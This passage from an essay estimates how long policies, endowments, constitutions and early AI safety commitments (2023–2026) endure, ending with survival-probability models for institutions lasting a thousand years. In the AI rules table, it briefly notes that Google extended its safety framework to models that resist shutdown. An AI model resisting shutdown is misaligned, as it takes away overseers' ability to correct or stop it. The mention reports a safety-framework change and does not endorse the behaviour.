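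Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years, but he thinks passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 more years on average. About 55 of those years fall within the first century, if the gap between passed and failed measures was 50 points at age 50 and 40 points at age 100. Roughly another 45 follow if the gap then shrinks by 60% in every later century, to 16 points in the second and about 6 in the third. He expects it to shrink more slowly, since most of the erosion happened in the early decades. But only measures from before about 1923 had reached age 100 when he wrote, and none had reached 200.

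Charities that campaign for new laws had typically assumed that a win brought a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the real figure is more than ten times that. One reader objected that some analysts choose a short period to allow for other doubts, such as whether a law achieves its aim. Freitas-Groff accepted the point and said that 50 to 100 years might be a reasonable period to use when allowing for such doubts.

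### Why most failed proposals stay away

The explanation that fits Freitas-Groff's data best is that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when unusually many people care about it, and their interest later falls back to its normal level. Few of them then organise a campaign to repeal a measure that won or to revive one that lost. Economists have often supposed instead that policies last because people adapt to them, as when a farmer buys land because of a subsidy and then fights to keep the subsidy. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies built up their own support like this, or that voters changed their minds after the vote.

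If this is right, obscure policies should last longest, and there is some sign that they do. The vote had a less lasting effect when a measure directly affected more people, or when newspapers had covered the subject heavily before the election season. Otherwise the results were very similar across topics and political leanings. Neither Freitas-Groff's own five-point rating of a policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost predicted how long the effect lasted. He also checked whether the effect came only from obsolete laws that nobody had bothered to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislators often repeal such laws.

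Policies whose size can be adjusted, such as taxes, seem to be an exception, since a weaker version may pass later. Public spending on land conservation may be another. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, compared American municipalities where such measures barely passed or barely failed. Those where a measure failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on the subject, on average, than those where one passed. This is consistent with the larger study, in which many proposals that narrowly failed also passed within a few years or decades, and it shows that organised supporters can bring a proposal back.

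The 40-point figure therefore applies to a proposal that already has backers, who may try again if they lose. A campaign for something nobody else would propose should make more difference. Freitas-Groff estimates an effect of about 60 points for a successful one, though this assumes that winning on the first attempt has the same effect on later policy as winning on the fifth.

### Beyond state referendums

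Narrow votes are useful because they resemble an experiment, but most laws pass more comfortably. A popular policy is more likely to pass later even if it fails now. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passing a measure was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for measures with more than 55 per cent support. He also collected smaller samples of votes in Congress and referendums abroad, and used existing data on laws passed by state legislatures. All showed a similar pattern over shorter periods, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

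Narrow elections can also have long effects. A blog article from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015) explains that American legislators who barely win a seat then have a large incumbency advantage, so voters may re-elect them for decades. The legislators keep voting as they did at the start, even in moderate districts that disagree with them. That effect depends on one person's career, whereas a law can outlast everyone who voted for it.

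Most research on how long government decisions last covers only the ones that succeeded. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 organisations in American federal departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. That is a loss of about 0.3 per cent a year, close to the rate at which the narrowly passed measures in Freitas-Groff's study disappeared. But David Lewis found that 62 per cent of all federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had already ended. Kaufman's sample left out the many weaker organisations that had ended before 1923, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation.

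Neither count shows what would have happened without the original decision. Freitas-Groff mentions a similar limitation in a paper on executive orders, where a later president might have issued the same order anyway. That paper found an even lower rate of repeal.

Laws that passed narrowly survived far more often than national constitutions. Only about 7 per cent of the constitutions old enough to have reached 100 years have done so. The comparison favours ordinary laws, because no American state has suffered a coup or a foreign conquest since 1900. In a country that had, an old law might not have survived just because nobody was paying attention to it.

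### Franklin's two hundred years

Neglect endangers an endowment more than a law, because somebody has to invest the money and decide how to spend it. In 1784 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published a parody of Benjamin Franklin's almanack, joking that Franklin would favour investing money for hundreds of years and then spending it on utopian projects. Franklin was amused and took up the idea, according to *Investing to give*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years.

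Franklin had started his printing business with loans from friends and wanted to help other young tradesmen in the same way. His will told the cities to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married men under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each could borrow £15 to £60 and had ten years to repay it. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. At the end of that period, the city would receive about a quarter of the total and the state government would receive the rest.

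| | Franklin's forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | £131,000 (about $580,000) | about $390,000 | about $90,000 |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 (about $18 million) | about $5 million | about $2.3 million |

The dollar forecasts use the exchange rate of Franklin's time. Prices rose more than tenfold over the two centuries, so the money's purchasing power fell even further short of the forecasts.

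Franklin's arithmetic was correct, but it required every pound to be on loan at 5 per cent all the time. Some borrowers failed to repay. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships, and Boston's managers moved most of the money into ordinary investments. Some of Franklin's descendants sued for the money in the 1890s and lost. His plans for public works also became outdated. He had suggested that Philadelphia pipe in water from a nearby creek, but by 1890 public waterworks had supplied the city for almost ninety years.

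Boston used its first instalment to found a trade school, which opened in 1908 with a matching gift from the industrialist Andrew Carnegie. In its trust's second century, Philadelphia lent mostly to home buyers. When the trusts ended in the early 1990s, most of Boston's money went to the same school, by then a private college, and Philadelphia put its share into scholarships for local students. The loans to apprentices had ended long before, but much of the money still went towards training young people for work.

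### Losing the money and losing the purpose

Franklin's cities kept his money and roughly kept his purpose. Other founders lost one, the other or both.

In medieval England, rich people endowed chantries, which paid priests to sing masses for the founder's soul. Many were meant to last forever. Parliament gave the Crown power over chantry property in 1545 and again, more thoroughly, in 1547. The government closed more than 2,000 of these foundations, pensioned off the priests and sold much of the land, but let some of their schools continue. The 1547 act also condemned the belief that masses could help the dead. Even if a founder had protected the money, the masses would have ended, because England's new Protestant rulers soon banned them.

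An Islamic endowment, or waqf, is permanent under most schools of Islamic law. The owner gives up a property so that its income can support a mosque, a school or sometimes a family. In the early nineteenth century Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, took over much of the farmland that waqfs held. In 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II put the largest waqfs under a government ministry, which continued to pay for mosques but diverted part of the income to the state. Those endowments still existed legally, but only some of their income served their founders' purposes.

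The Ford Foundation kept its money, but the family that created it lost control of its aims. Henry Ford's son Edsel set it up in 1936, and it became one of the richest charities in the world. It later moved to the political left, and in 1977 Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board, complaining that its staff showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for their work. Cold Button Issues describes this as a plan that backfired on its creators within a few decades. But nobody had written the family's aims down. The charter's only stated purposes were scientific, educational and charitable ones for the public welfare, and the trustees could reasonably say that they were serving them.

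A trust can also shrink without anyone seizing it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, gives the example of Wellington Burt, an American lumber magnate whose fortune his trustees held for almost a century. Its real value fell by about 75 per cent, despite enormous economic growth and no major scandal. Courts can also stop a trust from accumulating money. A New York lawyer named Holdeen set up trusts to run for up to 1,000 years and then pay for the abolition of taxes in Pennsylvania, but judges ordered the trustees to pay out the income every year.

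### How long a fund might last

Founders Pledge (2020) listed loss of assets and change of values as separate risks when it began planning a fund that might last for centuries or millennia. It opened such a fund in 2021. The earlier report, *Investing to give*, concluded that these risks affected its results less than investment returns or the chance of finding better uses for the money, because good design can mostly prevent them, for example by legally obliging the fund to give its money to charities. It also modelled a wait of only ten years, and even a fund with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long.

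The summary of the report gives no yearly rate, but its author, Sjir Hoeijmakers (2020), had published preliminary guesses. He put the risk of losing the assets at between 0.1 per cent a year, based on the risk of a global catastrophe, and 4 per cent, the rate at which American charities close. He guessed that the risk of a change of values was 2 per cent a year in the short term. The economist Philip Trammell looked briefly at institutions from the past thousand years that had clear values and were intended to last. He estimated both risks combined at 0.5 per cent a year, a figure he called very tentative, as Michael Dickens reports in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*.

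Dickens also calculated how often governments had confiscated investors' property across a whole country. Among 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, this happened only in Russia and China, a rate of about 0.05 per cent a year when countries are weighted by market size. The rate excludes seizures aimed at particular institutions, such as those that took the property of the chantries and many waqfs.

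| Yearly risk | What it represents | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Nationwide confiscation (Dickens) | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | Loss of assets, lowest estimate (Hoeijmakers) | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | Loss and change of purpose combined (Trammell) | 61% | 8% |
| 2% | Change of values (Hoeijmakers) | 14% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 4% | Closure of American charities | 2% | 1 in 490 million |

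These figures assume that the annual risks stay constant, and Hoeijmakers did not intend his 2 per cent to apply for centuries. Still, the table shows why the two risks need separate estimates. With a 0.1 per cent annual risk of losing the assets and a 2 per cent annual risk of changing purpose, 90 per cent of funds would still have their money after 100 years, but only 12 per cent would also serve their original purpose. Counting surviving endowments would therefore greatly overstate how often founders' purposes last.

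A broad purpose lowers a fund's recorded risk of drift, just as easy amendment lengthens a constitution's recorded life. Founders Pledge first proposed that its fund should benefit all sentient beings, whenever they exist. Future trustees could adapt that aim to new circumstances, but if they abandoned it, that would be hard to prove.

Gwern and Trammell disagree about how much we can learn from the many endowments that failed. Trammell argues that many waqfs often closed at once. If a region has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a confiscation that destroys all its waqfs, each waqf has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Yet a historian could easily find that all of a billion waqfs had failed, and conclude that the chance was below one in a billion. Gwern replies that if a billion waqfs all failed, that is a real fact about waqfs, and the correlation between their failures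 affects only how uncertain the estimate is.

That uncertainty is very large, so Trammell's point matters more than Gwern allows. For example, England had had perpetual chantries for roughly 350 years when Parliament ended more than 2,000 of them at once. Treating this as a single event in 350 years gives an estimated hazard of about 0.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from below 0.01 to about 1.6 per cent. A new endowment would probably last a thousand years at the lowest rate but less than fifty at the highest. Gwern's claim that many of the defunct endowments were meant to be permanent is better supported, since few people who paid for a monastery or an annual mass expected it to stop after a century.

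### The record of projects for the far future

The blog Cold Button Issues considers Franklin's bequest a failure even though the money survived. It argues that the bequest did very little compared with his work as a diplomat and a founder of the United States, and that he might have achieved more by spending the money on another party for his French allies. The blog also counts communist revolutions as failures, since they did terrible harm immediately for the sake of a future that never came. It argues that the people who helped later generations most were usually trying to help their contemporaries or their children.

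One reader answered that supporters of very long-term funds already expect at least 90 per cent of them, and perhaps 99 per cent, to achieve almost nothing, but hope that a rare success will make up for the rest, as it does for investors in new companies. Another found this too convenient, since investors can point to companies that succeeded and nobody has yet pointed to a very long-term fund that did. If one fund in a hundred succeeds, there is a 61 per cent chance that the first fifty all fail, and it would take about 300 independent failures to rule out that success rate with 95 per cent confidence. A few famous failures are therefore too little evidence to refute the hope, though they give no reason to hold it.

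The total good that such projects have done is also a poor measure of whether they work, because so few people have attempted them. If only one person in a thousand works for the distant future, the other 999 will probably achieve more in total, even if that one person is unusually effective.

Readers also suggested successful examples, such as the preamble to the American constitution, which mentions posterity, and President Kennedy's case for limits on nuclear testing, which appealed to the rights of future generations. The blogger had intended to count only projects meant mainly to benefit the far future, which would exclude most of these. But that rule might also exclude the communists, who generally expected results within a generation or two. With so few clear cases, the conclusion depends heavily on which ones a writer counts.

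Successes picked in this way can't supply a base rate either, as one of the readers who offered them admitted, because they aren't a representative sample. The list of funds that Founders Pledge planned to study has the same weakness, since nearly all of them are survivors, including the Nobel Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, university endowments and the Catholic Church. In reply to his readers, the blogger suggested rating political parties' manifestos by how much attention they gave to the distant future, then checking how those parties did in office, which would at least bring forgotten parties into the sample.

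## The first AI rules and pledges, 2023 to 2026

Governments and companies started making formal commitments about advanced AI so recently that we can list them from the beginning, before anyone forgets the ones that failed. The table selects commitments regardless of how they turned out, to avoid picking only failures. It includes the first broad measure on AI or generative AI that the United States, the European Union and China each adopted in 2023 or 2024, and the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in those years. The last column gives the time until someone weakened the main promise or, where nobody had, until the end of 2025.

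| Commitment | Start | Main promise | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Security reviews for public services that could sway opinion | Still in force at the end of 2025, with new labelling rules | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic dropped the pause in February 2026 | 2.4 |
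| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Developers report large training runs and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Release only models with medium risk or less after safeguards | In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a risky model without them | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them | Google extended it in 2025 to manipulation and to models that resist shutdown | 1.6 |
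| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Legal duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 and added new bans | 2.0 |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Its promises were conditional. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

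Anthropic's implied promise to pause had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026, after 29 months, version 3.0 removed the promise.

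Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. One company might also be unable to build some of the later safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Governments had meanwhile turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

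The policy itself puts more weight on competition. If one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a company required to pause at a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it.

Anthropic had foreseen some of this. In 2023 it already thought it probably could not meet the highest standards alone, and it hoped that by the time it had to meet them, governments would see the danger and help. The promise therefore depended on government help, and Anthropic was too optimistic about getting it.

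Critics saw the change as a broken commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider safety commitments from AI companies worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding.

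Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They still view the change fairly favourably, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. If they are right that Anthropic would not have paused, 29 months overstates how long the promise constrained anyone.

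The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk of catastrophe, but has not yet matched them itself. In a close race against careless rivals, where a pause would hurt the company most, the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider one.

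Less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds, AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

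METR, an outside evaluator, had reached a similar view of earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

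Under the old policy, reaching such a threshold would have required new safeguards or a pause, unless Anthropic used its exception. We can't tell which would have happened, because the company had never fully defined those safeguards. But Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it might have become difficult to keep.

Anthropic delayed a model after its promise to pause had gone, though it had never invoked that promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also said it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. His essay making the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days,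 but still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### What Anthropic kept

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that its original policy called for, but it also narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 of the policy promises to maintain the safeguards whatever competitors do. An earlier review by Anthropic (2026) of its first year under the policy found only small lapses, such as a set of tests that finished three days late.

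Version 3.0 also introduced public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One was to build an automated system that finds flaws in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has also been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

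Publishing a framework has become much more widespread than promising to pause. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted a framework, and California, New York and the EU have begun to require them by law. A company that wanted to stop publishing one would now have to persuade legislators as well as its own board.

### The American executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results, and it gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on the day he returned to office. His *Executive Order 14148* (2025) describes the orders it cancels as "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential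 Memorandums* reproduces the list, which also includes orders on climate, ethics and federal contracts.

Three days later, Trump told agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with his own policy. The duty to report training runs ended. But agencies kept their chief AI officers and their public lists of AI uses, because the White House budget office kept both requirements when it rewrote its instructions in April 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up around the time of the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new name and instructions put less emphasis on safety, but it continued to test models.

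Much of what survived was administrative and placed little burden on AI companies. Some of the content outlasted the text, as happens when a constitution is replaced, but the main obligation on developers did not.

### The European postponement

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and legislators planned to phase in all its rules by August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's amending regulation (2026). The Act bans some uses of AI. It also puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

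According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to change the AI Act's timetable. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they will start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

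The EU said it moved the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement bodies (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready, so companies can't count on another extension, although legislators could move the dates again.

The delay may permanently exempt some systems. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design after the duties begin. If a company starts selling a recruitment tool in 2027 and never redesigns it, employers could use it for years without it falling under those duties. The original timetable would have covered the same tool.

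In other respects the EU strengthened the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* finds that the change rolled back no rule already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. One new ban covers systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

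The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

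### A yearly rate from six cases

Four of the six commitments were weakened or revoked over about 11 years of observation, summed across all six. That gives a hazard of about 0.36 a year. If the hazard is constant, a commitment has a 31 per cent chance of losing some or all of its main promise within a year, and half would do so within 1.9 years. Because there were only four events, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, running from 9 to 61 per cent for the yearly chance and from nine months to seven years for the half-life.

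The estimate also depends on what counts as weakening. Leaving out the European postponement, because the same regulation added bans, lowers the yearly chance of weakening to 23 per cent. Dating Anthropic's change to October 2024, when it widened its exception, raises the chance to 34 per cent. If China's rules and Google DeepMind's framework also lasted through 2026 without being weakened, the chance would be 27 per cent.

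Outright repeal is rarer. Only the American order has been repealed completely, which suggests a rate of about 8 per cent a year, though a single case is consistent with rates from 0.2 to 44 per cent. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 4.6 per cent for national constitutions, because that figure also leaves out amendments.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened their promises with the same competitors in mind. The change of government in Washington ended the executive order and contributed to the political climate that Anthropic cited.

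### Why the early record may mislead

The oldest commitment on the list began in August 2023, so the list contains no evidence about the risk of weakening after the first few years. New constitutions also face a higher risk than old ones, and the same may be true of AI rules. There is no good reason to expect the rate of 0.36 a year to stay constant for ten years. If it did, only about one commitment in forty would last that long without being weakened.

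AI has also changed a great deal while these rules have been in force. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chatbots, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, a revision roughly every four months, and it rewrote the definition of automated research twice after version 3.0. Some of these revisions were needed to keep the policy relevant. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 could easily stay in force for decades if nobody used such chatbots any more.

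Public attention may be another reason for the high rate. In Freitas-Groff's study of narrow votes, the outcome had less lasting effect when newspapers had covered the subject heavily, and few subjects got more coverage than AI in these years. The rules still in force could become much safer from repeal if attention moves elsewhere, but that may never happen if AI becomes more important.

All six commitments also depend on people to enforce them, who can change their minds or lose elections. The record is therefore a poor test of MacAskill's argument, which is about rules that AI systems would enforce.

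## What the cases share, and what they imply for a thousand years

The oldest AI rules are about three years old, so any estimate of how long such choices might last must start from older cases. In the table, the typical lifetimes for German attitudes and narrow votes measure how fast an effect shrinks, while the others measure when something ends.

| Case | What lasted | Typical lifetime | Longest survivor | Intended? | Strength of evidence |
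|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | The document in force | Half end by age 15–19 | United States, 237 years so far | Yes | Strong |
| Premodern states and empires | Central rule | Means of about 220 to 330 years | Elam and the Pandyas, about 2,000 years | Mostly | Moderate, dates disputed |
| Autocracies since 1946 | The regime | Median of 14 years | Several monarchies, still in power | Yes | Strong |
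| Peru's mita | Lower living standards | Unknown | Still present in 2019, 207 years after abolition | No | Weak to moderate |
| Antisemitism in German towns | Differences between towns | Half-life of at least 190 years | Nearly 600 years | No | Moderate, disputed |
| East German attitudes | Support for a larger state | One to two generations (forecast) | Still present after 27 years | Partly | Moderate |
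| Religious communes | The community | Half-life of 15 years | Hutterites, since the sixteenth century | Yes | Moderate |
| Christianity | Texts, rites and some rules | Nobody has counted new religions | List of New Testament books, 1,659 years so far | Partly | Weak as a base rate |
| Abolition of slavery | The legal ban | Too recent to estimate | Haiti, 222 years so far | Yes | Strong on the law, weak on contingency |
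| Narrow American votes | The vote's effect on policy | Half-life of about 50 years | 100 years, the limit of the data | Yes | Strong |
| Perpetual endowments | The money, less often its purpose | Guesses only | English chantries, up to about 350 years | Partly | Weak |
| AI rules and pledges | The main promise | Half-life of 1.9 years | China's measures, 2.4 years by the end of 2025 | Yes | Weak, six cases |

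Researchers have the most complete records for constitutions, modern autocracies and the outcomes of narrow votes. These records include the failures, and none of the three typically lasts more than about 50 years. The evidence for spans of many centuries comes from empires with disputed dates, statistical effects that may be due to chance, and religions, where the failures are mostly forgotten. Some of those long spans are certainly real, but we can't say how often people who aim for one succeed.

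### Three patterns, and cases that don't fit them

Institutions often keep their names after their rules or aims change. Norway kept its constitution but changed what was in it, the papacy outlived its ban on charging interest, and the Ford Foundation still carries the Ford name although the family lost control of the foundation's aims. Keeping a name takes little effort, and reformers may meet less resistance if they leave it alone.

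Rules can also outlast the states that impose them. In imperial China, the Confucian standard that the Mongols set for the civil service examinations outlasted both their dynasty and the next one. The ban on slavery has outlasted the British Empire. In both cases, the successors had their own reasons to keep what they inherited.

The table also suggests that unintended effects can outlast plans. The viceroy who organised the mita wanted silver, but it also had an effect he did not intend, which was that Peruvian villagers were still poorer in 2019. But Bishop Athanasius wanted Christians to use the 27 books on his list, and nearly all Christians still do. That intended effect has lasted longer than any unintended one in the table.

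We should also expect the longest-lived effects to be unintended simply because any action has far more side effects than aims. Suppose a policy has one intended effect and 99 unintended ones, all equally likely to disappear in any given year. The last to disappear will be an unintended one 99 times out of 100, even though intended effects last just as long on average. Researchers also look specifically for old side effects that are still visible, and Conley and Kelly's corrections weaken the evidence for many of those they have found.

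Adaptable institutions seem to last longer. Constitutions that are easy to amend outlast rigid ones, and Judaism continued after the Temple's destruction because rabbis found a substitute for sacrifice. But the American constitution has lasted despite being very hard to amend, and the religious communes that demanded the most of their members outlasted the lenient ones.

Anthropic's safety policy has been revised many times and is still in force, but its implied promise to pause is gone. Flexibility seems to help institutions and their policies last, sometimes by letting them drop their original commitments. A founder who wants an organisation to exist in the year 3000 should probably make it easy to change. Keeping it doing the same thing until then is harder, and the communes suggest that strict rules help only if the members believe in them.

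### Extrapolating from a lifetime of 200 years

Suppose a new institution has a mean life of 200 years, which is close to Arbesman's estimate for ancient empires and far above the figures for constitutions or autocracies. If its risk of ending in any given year is constant, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is exp(−1,000/200), or about 0.7 per cent. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is exp(−50), which is effectively zero.

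The hazard might instead fall with age. One simple rule is that something of age s has a chance s/t of reaching age t, so half of all cases end before they double their age, and something 250 years old has a 25 per cent chance of reaching 1,000. The rule can't be applied at age zero, where it would give every new institution no chance of surviving. If it holds only from age ten, an institution that reaches ten has a 1 per cent chance of reaching 1,000.

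Lindy's law is the related observation that things that don't wear out, such as technologies, have a longer expected future the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long detectable signs of technology last, assumes that expected remaining life is a constant a times current age, and shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law. The chance of surviving from age s to age t is (s/t)^(1 + 1/a).

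If something's expected remaining life equals its current age, a is 1 and the power is 2. Its chance of lasting from year 250 to year 1,000 is then (1/4)², or about 6 per cent. The plain s/t rule is the extreme case in which a is infinite, because a few survivors last so long that the average remaining life has no finite value.

| Assumption about something aged 250 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 10,000 |
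|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean life 200 years | 2.4% | Under 1 in a billion billion |
| Constant hazard, mean life 298 years | 8% | About 1 in 160 trillion |
| Expected remaining life equal to age | 6% | 1 in 1,600 |
| Chance of s/t | 25% | 2.5% |

The mean of 298 years comes from Ciliberti's list of 168 empires. At least five of them reached 1,000 years, which is about as many as a constant hazard predicts. A constant hazard also predicts that about 73 would reach age 250. Under the s/t rule, a quarter (250/1,000) of those 73, or about 18, would reach 1,000 years, which is too many.

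The version with a power of 2 predicts four or five, so it fits about as well as the constant hazard. It fits Elam and the Pandyas better, since it predicts about one empire lasting 2,000 years, while the constant hazard predicts only 0.2. The choice between the two curves therefore depends on whether historians are right to count each of those kingdoms as a single state. At 10,000 years the curves differ by a factor of about a hundred billion.

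Waiting for more data would help very slowly. If a historian followed twenty institutions, all aged 250, for another fifty years, about 16 should survive under a constant hazard with a mean life of 200 years, and about 17 under the s/t rule. Chance alone often moves such a count by two, so the historian would need more than 400 institutions of that age to tell the two models apart reliably.

### Adding a small chance of permanence

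Now suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance that the institution faces no hazard at all, and a 99 per cent chance that it is an ordinary case with a mean life of 200 years. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is

0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−5) = 0.017,

or 1.7 per cent. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is 1 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of permanence.

The mean life estimated from historical cases still matters at 1,000 years. If ordinary cases had a mean life of 400 years instead of 200, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 1.7 to 9 per cent, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years would stay at 1 per cent. With the mean life at 200 years, cutting the chance of permanence from 1 to 0.1 per cent would roughly halve the chance of lasting 1,000 years, from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent, and reduce the chance of lasting 10,000 years by nine-tenths.

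"No hazard" here means a yearly hazard too small to matter over the period being considered. An institution with a one in 100,000 chance of ending each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years but almost no chance of lasting a million. Expecting a choice to last for millions of years therefore requires believing in a much more stable condition than expecting it to last ten thousand.

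History can put a rough upper limit on the chance of permanence under past conditions. Nearly all premodern states have ended. If all 324 in the study by Scheffer and colleagues had ended, and each were an independent case, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.9 per cent of such states were permanent. Even a 0.5 per cent chance of permanence, which is within that limit, would determine our estimate of the chance that a state lasts 10,000 years. The limit also doesn't apply to conditions that no premodern state experienced, such as AGI enforcing the rules.

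The longer the institution lasts, the more likely it is to be permanent. That chance rises from 1 per cent at the start to 11 per cent after 500 years and 60 per cent after 1,000. Tarsney makes the same point more generally. If we don't know how fast effects disappear, the lowest rate we think possible eventually dominates the calculation.

### Thorstad on the rarity of large effects

Thorstad argues that large long-run impacts are too improbable to matter much. His argument depends on how fast the probability falls as the impact gets larger. He calls a fast fall "rapid diminution" and thinks most actions show it. If an impact ten times as large is one-fifth as likely, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the expected value as the step before, and remote possibilities of enormous impact dominate the total. If it is instead one-hundredth as likely, each step adds only a tenth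 as much, and ordinary effects dominate.

Under a constant hazard, the probability that an institution survives eventually falls faster than the duration grows, which is what Thorstad calls rapid diminution. This doesn't happen under the mixture, where the probability falls only from 1.7 to 1 per cent between 1,000 and 10,000 years, while the duration grows tenfold. Anyone who accepts even a small chance that an institution is permanent therefore rejects Thorstad's claim for that institution, so the disagreement is over whether that small chance is justified.

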